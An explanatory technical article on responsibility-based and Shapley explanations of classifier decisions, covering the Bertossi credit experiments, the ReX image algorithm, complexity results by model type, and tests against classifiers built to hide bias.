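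They also show that SHAP is hard to compute under the product distribution. The class *#P* contains problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has, and a *#P-hard* problem is at least as hard as all of them. Their proof uses formulas such as (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3), which is true for five of its eight possible inputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), the SHAP scores must add up to 1 − 5/8 = 3/8. Anyone who could compute SHAP scores quickly could therefore add them up to find how many inputs make the formula true. Nobody knows a fast way to count those inputs for all formulas of this kind.

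The result holds even when the analyst has the formula, although access to the internals makes SHAP fast to compute for some models, such as decision trees. COUNTER needs only one altered input per feature for the same formulas. The full Resp score has no such guarantee, because its search through contingencies can also grow exponentially.

### The credit experiment

In the 2020 study, Bertossi and colleagues tested both scores on credit data that FICO had released for a public challenge. The data cover 10,459 applicants with 23 features each, and the label records whether the applicant later made a payment more than 90 days late. They trained a classifier on most of the data and ran it on 1,975 other applicants. It rated 1,020 of them as bad risks, which we can treat as refusals.

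They compared Resp and SHAP with an explanation that Chen and colleagues had designed for one credit model. That model sorts the 23 features into ten groups, such as delinquency. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, estimates a risk for each group, and another logistic regression combines the ten risks. The explanation selects the two groups that add most to the final risk, then up to two features with the highest weights in each. It requires access to the model's internals, whereas Resp and SHAP used only its outputs.

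For Resp, the study used the product distribution and allowed contingencies of at most one feature. This left 101 of the 1,020 refusals without an explanation. For SHAP, it used the empirical distribution because calculating SHAP exactly was infeasible under the product distribution.

The study mainly compared the top four features that each method chose. Resp shared at least one of them with the model-specific explanation for 86.8% of refusals, and SHAP did so for 88.5%. The study also used the *Jaccard coefficient*, which divides the number of features that two sets share by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. Resp was closer to the model-specific explanation, with an average coefficient of 0.276 against 0.213 for SHAP. The coefficient between Resp and SHAP was 0.263.

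These percentages overstate how much the methods agree. Two sets of four features picked at random from 23 would share at least one about 56% of the time. The Jaccard coefficient of two sets of four is 1/7 (0.14) if they share one feature and 1/3 (0.33) if they share two, so the methods typically agreed on one or two features out of four. However, most of the cases where Resp shared no feature with the model-specific explanation were refusals for which Resp gave no explanation. For the other 919 refusals, the two explanations shared at least one feature about 96% of the time.

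Agreement with the model-specific explanation is a doubtful measure of quality anyway. For one applicant, that explanation ranked two features about late payments highest, but changing either one would not have changed the decision. It ranked an external risk rating third, although raising the rating from 61 to 81 would have reversed the refusal. By the study's published weights, this change cuts the estimated risk from 0.61 to about 0.37. The explanation did not reflect this effect because it was computed only from the weights for the applicant's current values. If Resp is judged by how closely it matches such an explanation, it will be rated lower whenever it finds a real counterfactual cause that the explanation misses.

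The comparison with SHAP has a different weakness because the two scores used different distributions. The time since the applicant's last credit inquiry, excluding the latest week, ranked first more often than any other feature under both Resp and the model-specific explanation, but it never ranked first under SHAP. Bertossi and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's use of the empirical distribution. Applicants with any given value of this feature were about equally likely to be good or bad risks, so revealing it first hardly moved the average. Revealing it late had no effect, because by then the applicant was usually the only matching record left. The researchers conjecture that SHAP would rank the feature higher under a better distribution, so the experiment can't show which score is better in itself.

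The study also credits Resp because its top features varied most between applicants. Individual explanations should vary if applicants are refused for different reasons, but choosing features at random would also produce plenty of variety. The classifier was also a reconstruction, because the description of the original model left out too much to reproduce it. The evidence that Resp gives "similar or better quality" is therefore weak. The example of the external risk rating is more persuasive than the averages, because anyone who can query the classifier can check it.

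### The fraud data and later work

Bertossi and colleagues used the second dataset to see how the number of buckets affects the scores and the time needed to compute them. The dataset contains 284,807 card transactions with 30 numerical features, and 492 of the transactions were fraudulent. A logistic regression flagged 846 transactions in a test sample of 28,481. A sample of that size would contain only about 49 frauds, so most of the explanations were for false alarms.

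| Buckets per feature | Resp, all flagged transactions | SHAP, all flagged transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | under 4 minutes | not reported |
| 100 | not reported | stopped after 24 hours |
| 500 | about 11 hours | over 16 hours |
| 8,000 | not reported | 17 minutes |

More buckets make Resp slower because it has more values to try, especially in pairs. With more buckets, fixing a few features soon leaves only one matching transaction, which makes the SHAP scores faster to calculate but less informative. The features that Resp ranked first changed little between 10 and 500 buckets, so on these data an analyst could have used 10 and saved most of the running time.

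The paper gives conflicting figures for the agreement between Resp and SHAP at 500 buckets. According to the main text, 85% of the top-four sets shared at least two features, and the average Jaccard coefficient was 0.22. Those figures can't both be right, since 85% of sets sharing at least two features would bring the average to at least 0.28. According to the appendix, 84% shared one or two features and 10.5% shared none, which fits an average of 0.22.

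Approximating SHAP with KernelSHAP saves time but often changes which features rank highest. On the credit data, the exact calculation took 19.8 seconds per applicant and KernelSHAP took 0.78 seconds. For 58% of applicants, the two shared at most two of their top four features.

*The Shapley Value in Database Management* (2024) still refers to the 2020 study for an experimental comparison of Resp and SHAP. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) introduced another causal score based on averages and compared it with SHAP, a causal variant of SHAP, and actual causality. Its notebooks reproduce the worked examples and benchmark results. A fairer test of Resp would compare it with SHAP under the same distribution, on a classifier small enough to compute both exactly.

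## The ReX procedure for images

Exhaustive search is too slow to score the pixels of an ordinary photograph. ResNet50 takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so each image has 50,176 pixels and about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels. At 100 queries a second, testing every pair would take about 146 days, and testing every triple would take more than 6,000 years. These tests would probably still not find an explanation, because most image explanations need far more than three pixels. An unusually small one on ReX's home page, for a photograph of a ladybird, covers 0.04% of the image. In a 224 by 224 image, that is about 20 pixels, and there are about 4 × 10^75 different sets of 20 pixels to test.

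ReX avoids this by scoring large blocks of pixels first, then examining in more detail only those that help to keep the label. Chockler and colleagues published the full algorithm in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2026. The algorithm ranks the pixels by an approximation of their sufficient responsibility, then uses the ranking to select a small set that keeps the label.

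### Ranking the pixels

With the default settings, the ranking works like this:

1. Query the original image and record its label.
2. Cut the image at random into four rectangular regions.
3. Query the image with each combination of regions visible and the rest masked. There are 15 combinations with at least one visible region, but one of them is the whole image, so 14 new queries are enough.
4. Give each region a score based on the combinations that kept the label.
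5. Choose a combination that kept the label, divide its regions into four again and return to step 3. Stop when the regions have fewer than 10 pixels or when all four have the same score.
6. Share each region's score equally among its pixels.
7. Start again from step 2 with a new random cut, for 20 starts in all, and average the pixel scores.

Suppose the first cut produces regions 0 and 1 at the top and 2 and 3 at the bottom, and the label stays the same as long as both left-hand regions, 0 and 2, are visible. If ReX masked region 2 while dividing region 0, every combination would lose the label, so it keeps region 2 visible. It then keeps region 0 visible while it divides region 2. A region gains no extra score while it is only being kept visible.

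The published algorithm further divides every combination with a score above 0. The default settings, which Chockler and colleagues used in their experiments, keep only the combination with the smallest visible area. This greatly reduces the number of queries, but each start then refines only one combination at each step and can miss a second object that would also have been enough for the classification.

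ReX uses 20 starts partly because different starts can follow different trails, and partly because a single cut may be uninformative. If the object is in the middle of the image, a cut through the centre may give all four regions the same score, and ReX then needs a different cut to distinguish them. Chockler and colleagues show the effect of adding starts on a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it. After one start, the map is crude. With more starts, it has separate peaks on either side of the person, and after 100, the highest peak is around the rear tyre.

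The values on the finished map are useful only for ranking pixels. A region of 10 pixels with a score of 1/2 gives each pixel 0.05, whereas a region of 12,544 pixels with a score of 1 gives each pixel about 0.00008. These values depend on the size of the regions ReX happened to cut, but a pixel's sufficient responsibility depends on the smallest minimal sufficient set of pixels that contains it. The software also differs from the published algorithm in how it combines the maps from different starts. According to ReX's *Configuration*, it multiplies them by default and adds them only on request, which changes how the final map looks but has a limited effect on the explanation.

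### Adding pixels until the label returns

The second half of the algorithm starts with a fully masked image. It restores pixels one at a time, from the highest-ranked down, and queries the classifier after each until the original label returns. The restored pixels are the explanation. To reduce the number of queries, the software restores 10 pixels at a time by default, so it can restore up to nine more than needed to recover the label.

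This step doesn't require the pixels to be adjacent, so an explanation may consist of several separate patches. For the bus, one explanation includes the front tyre and a very small piece of the rear tyre, and another consists of the rear tyre area alone. Users who want a single patch can choose a spatial search instead, which looks for an explanation within 25 pixels of the highest-ranked pixel and widens the circle by 20% if it finds none.

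### A discrepancy in the scoring rule

The published description of step 4 contradicts itself. Under the rule in the text, a region's score is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of masked regions in any altered image that shows the region, keeps the label, and would lose the label if that region were masked too.

In the photograph where regions 0 and 2 are both needed, the unmasked image keeps the label, and masking region 0 loses it. Nothing is masked beforehand, so k is 0 and region 0 scores 1. Region 2 scores 1 for the same reason. But Chockler and colleagues write that each region has a responsibility of 0.5. Their definition of sufficient responsibility also gives 0.5, because the smallest sufficient set contains two regions.

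The rule in the text computes change-based responsibility, where masking is the only change allowed and the k masked regions are the contingency set. The two scores differ in most simple cases. In the table, adding regions to a combination that keeps the label never changes the label.

| What is enough to keep the label | Region | Sufficient responsibility | Rule in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| region 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
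| regions 0 and 2 together | 0, 2 | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| regions 0, 1 and 2 together | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 each | 1 each |
| either region 0 or region 2 | 0, 2 | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| either region 0, or regions 1 and 2 together | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| | 1, 2 | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

In the last case, the choice changes the ranking as well as the numbers. Region 0 ranks above regions 1 and 2 under the definition, but all three tie under the rule in the text.

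Leaving out the unmasked image does not fix the rule. Regions 0 and 2 would then score 1/2 each when both are needed, but a region that is enough by itself would also score 1/2, and Chockler and colleagues say it should score 1. The pseudocode also omits the condition that masking the region must change the label. Followed literally, it gives all four regions a score of 1 every time, since the unmasked image shows them all and keeps the label, so the search would stop after the first cut.

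The software probably uses a different rule. *resp_maps*, the reference page for ReX's region-scoring code, lists a scoring function that takes one altered image and the user's settings. The *Configuration* page also describes responsibility as a property of an altered image that keeps the label. Such a function can easily count the image's visible regions, which is what the definition needs. Checking the effect of masking another region would be harder, because that depends on a different image. But neither page gives the formula, so the documentation does not settle which rule the software uses.

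Anyone who needs the scores themselves should check the source code or run ReX on a toy classifier with a known right answer. The discrepancy matters less to someone who only wants the final set of pixels. A poor ranking can make that set larger than necessary, but ReX still checks that the classifier gives it the same label as the full image.

### What ReX guarantees

The search always ends because each division makes the regions smaller, and ReX stops dividing them when they are small enough. Restoring pixels also ends, at the latest when the whole image is visible again.

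Chockler and colleagues prove that the number of queries is at most of order 2^s × n × N, where s is the number of regions in each division, n the number of pixels and N the number of starts. For four regions, 50,176 pixels and 20 starts, this is about 16 million. The proof assumes that each start divides a given region only once. The published algorithm could exceed the limit because it divides every promising combination of regions and these combinations overlap, but the default settings keep one combination at a time.

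The ranking normally needs far fewer queries. If each division cuts a region into equal quarters and the procedure keeps only one, seven divisions shrink the region from 50,176 pixels to about 3. With 15 combinations per division and 20 starts, that takes about 2,100 queries, or 21 seconds at 100 a second.

In ReX's tutorial, *Using ReX interactively*, ten starts on a photograph of a ladybird produced 1,106 altered images, of which 343 kept the label. The total is close to the estimate of 1,050 for ten starts. It equals 79 times 14, which suggests that the software made 14 queries per division and about eight divisions per start.

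ReX's most useful guarantee is that the pixels it returns are sufficient for the original label under the mask it used. It returns a set of pixels only after querying the classifier on the image with everything else masked and getting that label back. A third party can confirm this with one query, without knowing how ReX found the set.

ReX does not guarantee that the set is minimal, although its home page describes the explanations as "sufficient, minimal". The last group of pixels that ReX restored was needed to recover the label, but some earlier groups may be superfluous. The tutorial's explanation of the ladybird has 140 pixels, while the home page's explanation of the same photograph, also using ResNet50, has only 20. If both runs used the same weights, the 140-pixel set was seven times as large as necessary. The tutorial used half the default number of starts, and more starts generally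 lead to smaller explanations.

Chockler and colleagues write that ReX's explanations are "very close to minimal on real images". Their evidence is that the explanations are small, but they don't compare them with the smallest possible ones, which nobody can compute for a photograph. This comparison is possible for logical formulas, so *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches* (2025) adapts ReX to them. For a photograph, the analyst can at least mask each pixel of the explanation in turn and leave it masked if the label doesn't change. This takes one query per pixel but guarantees a minimal set only if the classifier is monotone in the strict sense.

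### When the search looks in the wrong place

ReX assumes that the most important pixels lie in the most important regions. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail if important pixels are surrounded by unimportant ones, especially in images designed to fool a classifier, but say they don't encounter this in practice.

ReX can fail when the pixels a classifier needs are spread across the image. For example, a classifier might label a photograph "watermarked" only if all 64 dots of a faint watermark are visible, each one pixel in size and arranged in eight evenly spaced rows of eight. Nearly every way ReX can cut the image into four regions puts dots in all of them. Masking any region then loses the label, so all four regions tie and the search stops without locating a single dot. Sometimes a cut near the edge separates a strip with no dots, which ReX can discard,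 but the same problem recurs in the rest of the image.

A new start helps when the object is in the middle of the image, but not here, because the dots are everywhere. The 64 dots are enough for the label and make up 0.13% of the image. If ReX restored the pixels in random order, it would restore 98% of the image on average before the last dot appeared. The result would still be a sufficient set, but a user might conclude that the classifier needed nearly the whole photograph.

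An explanation that covers most of an image may therefore mean either that the classifier needs that much of it or that the ranking failed. The tutorial advises users who get strange results to check how many altered images ReX examined and how far it divided the regions, since low numbers for either can be the cause. With the watermark, ReX would usually report that it had stopped after the first cut.

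### How ReX compares with other tools

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three image classifiers: ResNet50, ConvNeXt-Large, which is a newer convolutional network, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. They used four sets of images:

- a small version of the ImageNet validation set
- Pascal VOC2012, which has outlines of the objects in each photograph
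- ECSSD, a set of more complex scenes in which people have outlined the main object
- "Photobombing", a set that they made by covering parts of ImageNet photographs without changing the label

Most of the other tools produce a map of important pixels, not a sufficient set. To compare sizes, the researchers took each tool's map and restored pixels in rank order until the label returned, as ReX does. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet image that they had to restore. NoiseTunnel is a version of integrated gradients that adds random noise to the image to smooth the map.

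| Tool | ResNet50 | Vision transformer | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 33.6% | 6.2% |
| NoiseTunnel | 18.5% | 39.0% | 11.2% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 27.5% | not run | not run |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 38.7% | 13.9% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 47.1% | 34.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

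ReX had the smallest average explanation size on all four image sets with all three classifiers. On ResNet50, its average was 3.3% of the image, or about 1,670 pixels, the area of a 41-by-41 square. Its explanation sizes also varied less from image to image than Grad-CAM's, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points compared with 8.4.

According to the paper's introduction, ReX's explanations average 3% to 5% of the image. This is about right for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, but the averages for the vision transformer ranged from 14% to 22%. The paper also lists Grad-CAM among the best tools for the transformer, although it needed more of the image than any other tool did on that model, on all four sets. Grad-CAM was designed around a network's last convolutional layer, so a transformer is probably a poor test of it.

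The same people built ReX and ran the comparison, and explanation size is the measure that suits ReX best. ReX ranks pixels by checking which masked images keep the label, and the extraction step then tests the ranking in the same way. The other tools were not designed for this test. LIME, for instance, gives every pixel in a segment the same weight, so a segment that matters only because of one corner can add many unnecessary pixels. The comparison is fair for someone who wants a small sufficient set, but it is weaker evidence that ReX is better at identifying important pixels in general.

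All the tools ran with their default settings, which may have made some of them perform worse. Chockler and colleagues take KernelSHAP's poor results as a sign that it doesn't suit images, but the results could equally reflect how it was set up.

ReX is faster than its number of queries suggests. On one graphics processor, Grad-CAM produced a map almost instantly, the gradient-based methods took about 3 seconds, ReX and LIME about 4, and RISE about 10. Extracting a sufficient set raised the total to about 6 seconds for ReX and 4 for Grad-CAM. Sets with more pixels take longer to extract. At 10 pixels per query, an average ReX explanation for ResNet50 takes about 170 queries to extract and an average KernelSHAP explanation about 3,400. Grad-CAM is still faster for anyone with access to the network's layers, but its sufficient sets for ResNet50 are on average almost 50% larger than those from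 ReX.

### Agreement with what people see

The object outlines provide a test independent of ReX's own method, although the background may also contain valid evidence for a classification. On VOC2012, ReX did far better than any other tool. With ResNet50, an average of 64% of its explanation lay inside the outline, compared with 32% for the next best tool.

On ECSSD, however, at least one other tool did better than ReX with each classifier. With ResNet50, Grad-CAM had 67% of its explanation inside the outline, LIME 65% and ReX 62%. Chockler and colleagues reply that ReX's explanations are smaller, so fewer pixels fall outside in total. Multiplying the average explanation size by the average share outside the outline gives about 1.6% of the image for ReX and 2.8% for Grad-CAM, which supports this. They don't explain why ReX's large lead on VOC2012 disappears on ECSSD.

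In the Photobombing images, a patch covers part of the photograph, and a good explanation should avoid it. With ResNet50, 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patch. KernelSHAP came second with 92%, but its explanations covered two thirds of the image, so pixels chosen at random would probably score about the same. Grad-CAM, LIME and RISE all scored between 85% and 90%. ReX also came first with the other two classifiers, which makes this its most convincing result after the one on explanation size.

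### Insertion and deletion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced two further tests in 2018, along with RISE. An *insertion curve* plots the classifier's confidence in the original label as pixels are restored to a masked image, from most to least important. If the ranking is good, confidence rises early and the area under the curve is large. A *deletion curve* plots confidence as pixels are masked from the full image in the same order. Confidence should then fall early, leaving a small area.

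Chockler and colleagues divide each curve by the classifier's confidence in the full image to make images with different confidence levels comparable. The area under the curve can then exceed 1. If confidence is 0.5 for the full photograph but 0.7 when only the object is visible, the curve reaches 1.4, then falls as the background is added.

With ResNet50, ReX had the best insertion score on all four image sets. With ConvNeXt it was best on three, and came third behind LIME and Grad-CAM on Photobombing. With the vision transformer, LIME was best on every set:

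| Image set | LIME | ReX |
|---|---|---|
| VOC2012 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Photobombing | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| ECSSD | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The paper's general claim that ReX outperforms the other tools on insertion curves is too strong. The paper mentions one case where LIME is slightly ahead on the transformer, 0.73 to 0.72, but describes these figures as the share of the explanation inside the ECSSD outlines. They resemble the insertion scores, whereas the shares in the table are 0.55 for LIME and 0.53 for ReX.

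ReX does much worse on deletion. GradientSHAP had the lowest score in eleven of the twelve comparisons and NoiseTunnel in the other. On ImageNet with ResNet50, GradientSHAP scored 0.10 and ReX 0.34.

Chockler and colleagues argue that a low deletion score is not a sign of a good explanation, and that aiming for one makes sense only if the image contains a single explanation or the tool finds only one. In their example, the responsibility map for a photograph of starfish has four separate peaks, each of which is enough for the label. The insertion score is very good, at 0.97, but the deletion score is 0.32 because masking one peak leaves three others. A photograph of a bison, whose map has only one peak, has a deletion score of 0.10.

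This argument is partly right. Insertion tests whether the top-ranked pixels are enough to keep the label, and deletion tests whether masking them changes it. For a photograph of two starfish, a ranking that lists every pixel of one before any pixel of the other does well on insertion and badly on deletion. To do well on deletion, it would have to start with the pixels of both starfish that are most needed to recognise them. Deletion is therefore a reasonable test for someone who wants a set of pixels whose masking changes the label, but it is unfair to a tool that ranks pixels by sufficient responsibility. This effect cannot explain the whole gap between the tools, though, since they all explained the same images.

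The published figures support a stronger objection to deletion curves, which the paper does not make. If pixels are ranked at random, insertion and deletion should give about the same area under the curve, because an image with a random half of its pixels restored looks like one with a random half masked. KernelSHAP scored 0.25 on insertion and 0.26 on deletion for ImageNet with ResNet50, so its ranking was probably close to random. Yet its deletion score is lower, and so better, than those of ReX (0.34), LIME (0.33) and Grad-CAM (0.41). Masking scattered pixels seems to confuse the classifier quickly, whichever pixels they are. A low deletion score is therefore weak evidence that a ranking is good unless the analyst also reports the score for a random ranking.

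### Where ReX came from

ReX grew out of a software-testing method called *spectrum-based fault localisation*. To find a bug, this method runs a program on many tests and looks for statements that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. In 2020, Sun, Chockler and colleagues applied it to images in a tool called DeepCover, using masked images as the tests and pixels as the statements. DeepCover then restored pixels in rank order until the label returned, and ReX kept this step.

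In 2021, *Explanations for Occluded Images* replaced the statistical ranking with one based on responsibility. It dealt with photographs like the one of the bus, where something hides the middle of an object and the useful pixels lie on both sides. The 2026 paper includes part of that work. The software can now also look for several explanations of one image, and *3D ReX* (2025) applies the same procedure to three-dimensional brain scans, dividing volumes instead of rectangles.

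## What can be proved when the model's internals are open

If a bank gives an auditor its classifier's code, the responsibility scores stay the same, because their definition uses only inputs and labels, and opening the model changes neither. Access to the code does change how hard it is to find a score and whether the auditor can prove that no smaller contingency set exists.

In the worked example, the applicant (0, 0, 1, 0) had a steady job but no account, no guarantor and too much debt. Finding her scores took 13 queries, and the last two only showed that her job, x3, scores 0. Someone who can read the rule, output = x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)), can prove this without any queries, because the rule contains no NOT and so taking away a job can never turn a refusal into a grant. The same argument works for a rule with 100 features, where a proof by queries could take 2^99 altered inputs. The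 proof applies to the bank's real decisions only if the bank runs that code with the same threshold and data preparation.

Methods that read weights or gradients compute something other than responsibility. For example, two programs might each take a single feature x, which is 0 or 1. One calculates x, the other calculates the smaller of 2x and 1, and each returns label 1 if its result is at least 0.5. Both programs give the same labels, so x has responsibility 1 in both. But at x = 1, the gradient is 1 in the first program and 0 in the second, where the result is capped at 1. The model-specific explanation in the credit experiment also depends on how the model calculates its labels.

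### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose an applicant's total is 4 points too low for a loan. Changing feature a would add 5 points, b would add 3, c would add 2 and d would add 1. All the scores follow from these gains, without any queries:

| Feature | Gain | Smallest contingency set | Change-based responsibility | Sufficient responsibility, any other values |
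|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | empty | 1 | 1/2 |
| b | 3 | {c} or {d} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c | 2 | {b} | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| d | 1 | {b} | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The last column comes from the sets that guarantee a refusal. Holding either a and b or a, c and d fixed leaves possible gains of only 3 points. No smaller set is enough.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for any linear classifier with two-valued features, sorting the gains is enough to find both the fewest changes that alter the label and the smallest sufficient set. The fewest changes are the largest gains, added in descending order until they reach the total needed to alter the label. The smallest sufficient set comes from fixing the features with the largest gains until the remaining gains can't reach that total. With 100 features, adding the three largest gains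 shows whether changing three or fewer features can alter the label. Proving by queries that no such change can do so takes 166,750 altered inputs.

Sorting finds the highest score among the features, but not the score of each feature. Feature d scores 1/2 only because changing b leaves the applicant exactly 1 point short. If b added 2.5 points, no combination of the other features would leave her short by 1 point or less, and d would score 0. When there are many features and the gains have many digits, finding such a combination is as hard as *subset sum*, the NP-complete problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. If the gains are small whole numbers, a computer can find one quickly by recording which totals each number of changes can produce.

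The versions of the definition disagree again when some changes lose points. Suppose the applicant still needs 4 points and the only possible changes are worth 5, 1 and −2. Making the 5-point and −2-point changes leaves her 1 point short. The feature worth 1 point then scores 1/3 under the original definition but 0 under Halpern's 2015 version, because the 5-point change is enough on its own.

### Decision trees

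A decision tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. As a tree, the loan rule first tests x1 and refuses the loan if x1 is 0. Otherwise it tests x2 and grants the loan if x2 is 1. If x2 is 0, it tests x3 and refuses the loan if x3 is 0. If x3 is 1, it tests x4 and grants the loan only if x4 is 1. Two of the five leaves grant the loan. One requires x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, and the other requires x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 and x4 = 1.

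The applicant (0, 0, 1, 0) must change x1 and x2 to reach the first of these leaves, or x1 and x4 to reach the second. She therefore needs at least two changes to get a loan, so x1, x2 and x4 score 1/2 each. Neither leaf requires a change to x3, so x3 scores 0.

More generally, the leaves limit each feature's score. Changing a feature can be decisive only if the change leads to a leaf that requires the feature's new value. If every such leaf with the other label requires at least m changes, the feature scores at most 1/m.

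The exact score can be lower. For the applicant (0, 0, 1, 1), reaching the leaf that requires a guarantor takes two changes, so the missing guarantor's score is at most 1/2. The original definition gives it 1/3, because the guarantor is decisive only if the applicant first reaches a leaf that refuses people with an account, which takes two other changes. An auditor can find every exact score by comparing pairs of leaves in this way. A tree with two-valued features and 1,000 leaves has at most 250,000 pairs with different labels, which a computer can compare quickly.

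Counting changes also works for features with many values. A leaf might require an income above 61,500, and the auditor can read that threshold from the tree instead of sampling incomes.

Barceló and colleagues use a version of the count that avoids listing every path and covers *free binary decision diagrams*. These are like trees, but their branches can rejoin. No path tests the same feature twice. The procedure works up from the bottom and gives each node the fewest changes needed to reach the other label from there. This is the smaller of the values from its two branches, after adding 1 to the branch that requires a change. For the applicant (0, 0, 1, 0), the nodes for x4, x3 and x2 each get the value 1, and the node for x1 at the top gets 2.

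### How the difficulty depends on the type of model

Barceló and colleagues classify four questions by how hard they are to answer for each type of model. Here "fast" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and "sufficient" means sufficient whatever values the other features take.

| Question | Trees and free decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
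|---|---|---|---|
| What are the fewest changes that alter the label? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is a given set sufficient? | fast | fast | co-NP-complete |
| How many records with certain values fixed get label 1? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class *Σ₂ᵖ* contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could also solve any NP problem in a single step. Finding a small sufficient set of features for a network is in this class because an algorithm that guesses a set must still check that no combination of values for the other features changes the label.

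Finding the smallest sufficient set for a tree is NP-complete, even though the tree's flipping sets are easy to list. The smallest sufficient set is the smallest set that shares an element with every minimal flipping set, and computing it from the full list is still hard.

Explanations are hard to compute for neural networks because these networks can simulate any logical circuit. The networks in this study use *ReLU* units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. With inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) acts as a NOT gate and ReLU(x + y − 1) acts as an AND gate. A fast method for explaining networks, even those with only a few layers, would therefore also solve hard problems about circuits. Barceló and colleagues also compare depths, using a finer theory for cases where the number of changes is small. They prove that finding the fewest changes is harder for networks with 36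 layers than for networks with 6, under assumptions about that theory and the precision of the weights.

The last row of the table is relevant to weaker claims, such as that a set of features keeps the label in 95% of records. For linear classifiers, a computer can quickly approximate the number of records that keep the label, though computing it exactly is hard. For neural networks, no fast method gives even a good approximation under standard assumptions.

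*Even-if Explanations* (2024) extends the comparison to the largest number of changes that keep the label. The applicant (0, 0, 1, 0) could change her guarantor, job and debt all at once and still be refused a loan. Finding such cases is as hard as finding the fewest changes, and is again easier for linear classifiers and decision diagrams than for networks.

All these results describe the worst case, so they don't predict how long a particular trained network will take.

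### How a solver proves that no smaller set exists

Unlike a decision tree, a neural network has no leaves to read, so an auditor needs a *SAT solver*, which takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The auditor writes the classifier as a formula, requires the opposite label and allows at most k features to differ from the applicant's record. In any solution, the features that changed form a flipping set with at most k members. If there is no solution, no feature has a responsibility score of 1/k or more.

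Bertossi writes the loan circuit as a formula of this kind and treats the unexpected label as a fault to diagnose. Each feature gets a variable that is true if the feature is "abnormal", meaning its value differs from the applicant's. The formula is contradictory if every feature is normal and the output must be the opposite label. A set of abnormal features that removes the contradiction is a flipping set.

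For the applicant (0, 0, 1, 0) with k = 1, a grant requires x1 = 1, which uses up the one permitted change. The applicant still has x2 = 0 and x4 = 0, so the rest of the rule fails. This proves that no single change works, without trying all four. With k = 2, the solver finds {x1, x2} or {x1, x4}.

To score one feature, the formula needs two copies of the classifier. Both copies receive the same changes to the other features, but the feature itself changes only in the second. The first copy must return the original label, and the second must return the opposite one. If no solution exists with k or fewer other changes, the feature scores at most 1/(k+2). If no solution exists with any number of other changes, it scores 0. A bank could use this to prove that an applicant's sex scores 0.

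Other solvers handle numbers more directly. *SMT* solvers combine logic with arithmetic, and *integer programming* finds whole-number solutions to systems of linear inequalities. Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023) note in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* that researchers have used integer programming to explain neural networks and SMT to explain tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees.

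An integer program can represent a ReLU unit with input z and output y by adding a switch d, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ M × d,  y ≤ z + M × (1 − d).

M is a number larger than the absolute value of z can ever be. If d = 1, the inequalities force y to equal z, and if d = 0, they force y to be 0. Once every switch d has a value, the network is a linear classifier over the inputs that fit those settings. A network with 100 such units has up to 2^100 settings, so the solver has to discard large groups of them together. It discards a group by showing that even the most favourable case in it does not produce the other label.

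Many SAT solvers can also record the steps of a proof so that a separate, simpler program can check them. That record is a certificate, but a third party must also confirm that the formula matches the classifier. As with the answer-set programs, rounding can cause a mismatch, in this case because the network rounds its results and the formula may assume exact arithmetic.

### Scores from sets that are sufficient for any other values

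Biradar and colleagues study this stronger form of sufficient responsibility. In their example, a bank lends to anyone over 20 who is borrowing for education, to anyone with a credit score above 700, and to anyone with more than 50,000 in the bank. For an applicant who meets all three conditions, the minimal sufficient sets are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. Credit score and bank balance therefore each have a sufficient responsibility of 1, and age and purpose each have 1/2. Change-based responsibility gives all four features 1/3, because the applicant would have to fail all three conditions to lose the loan.

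They compare this score with two others that also start from the full list of minimal sufficient sets. The *Holler-Packel index* counts the sets that contain a feature. The *Deegan-Packel index* does the same but gives each set a weight of 1 divided by its size. Biradar and colleagues prove that each of the three is the only score with a certain list of properties. For responsibility, the list includes two about size:

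- A feature whose smallest sufficient set is smaller never gets a lower score.
- Treating several features as one never gives the combined feature more than the sum of their separate scores, provided each belongs to some minimal sufficient set.

If we merge age and purpose in the example, the merged feature scores 1, which is 1/2 + 1/2. These theorems help an analyst choose between the scores, but they don't show that applicants or auditors need the properties.

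The study tested the scores on classifiers built to hide a bias. Such a classifier decides by race or gender alone when a record is realistic, but uses harmless features when it looks artificial. LIME and SHAP rely heavily on artificial records, so they can miss the bias. One dataset covered 6,172 defendants in Florida, and the classifier secretly based its label on race and used two invented features as decoys. The table gives the share of test records for which race ranked first, with ties allowed.

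| Attack aimed at | The attacked method | Responsibility | Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0% | 92% | 85% each |
| SHAP | 42% | 95% | 87% each |

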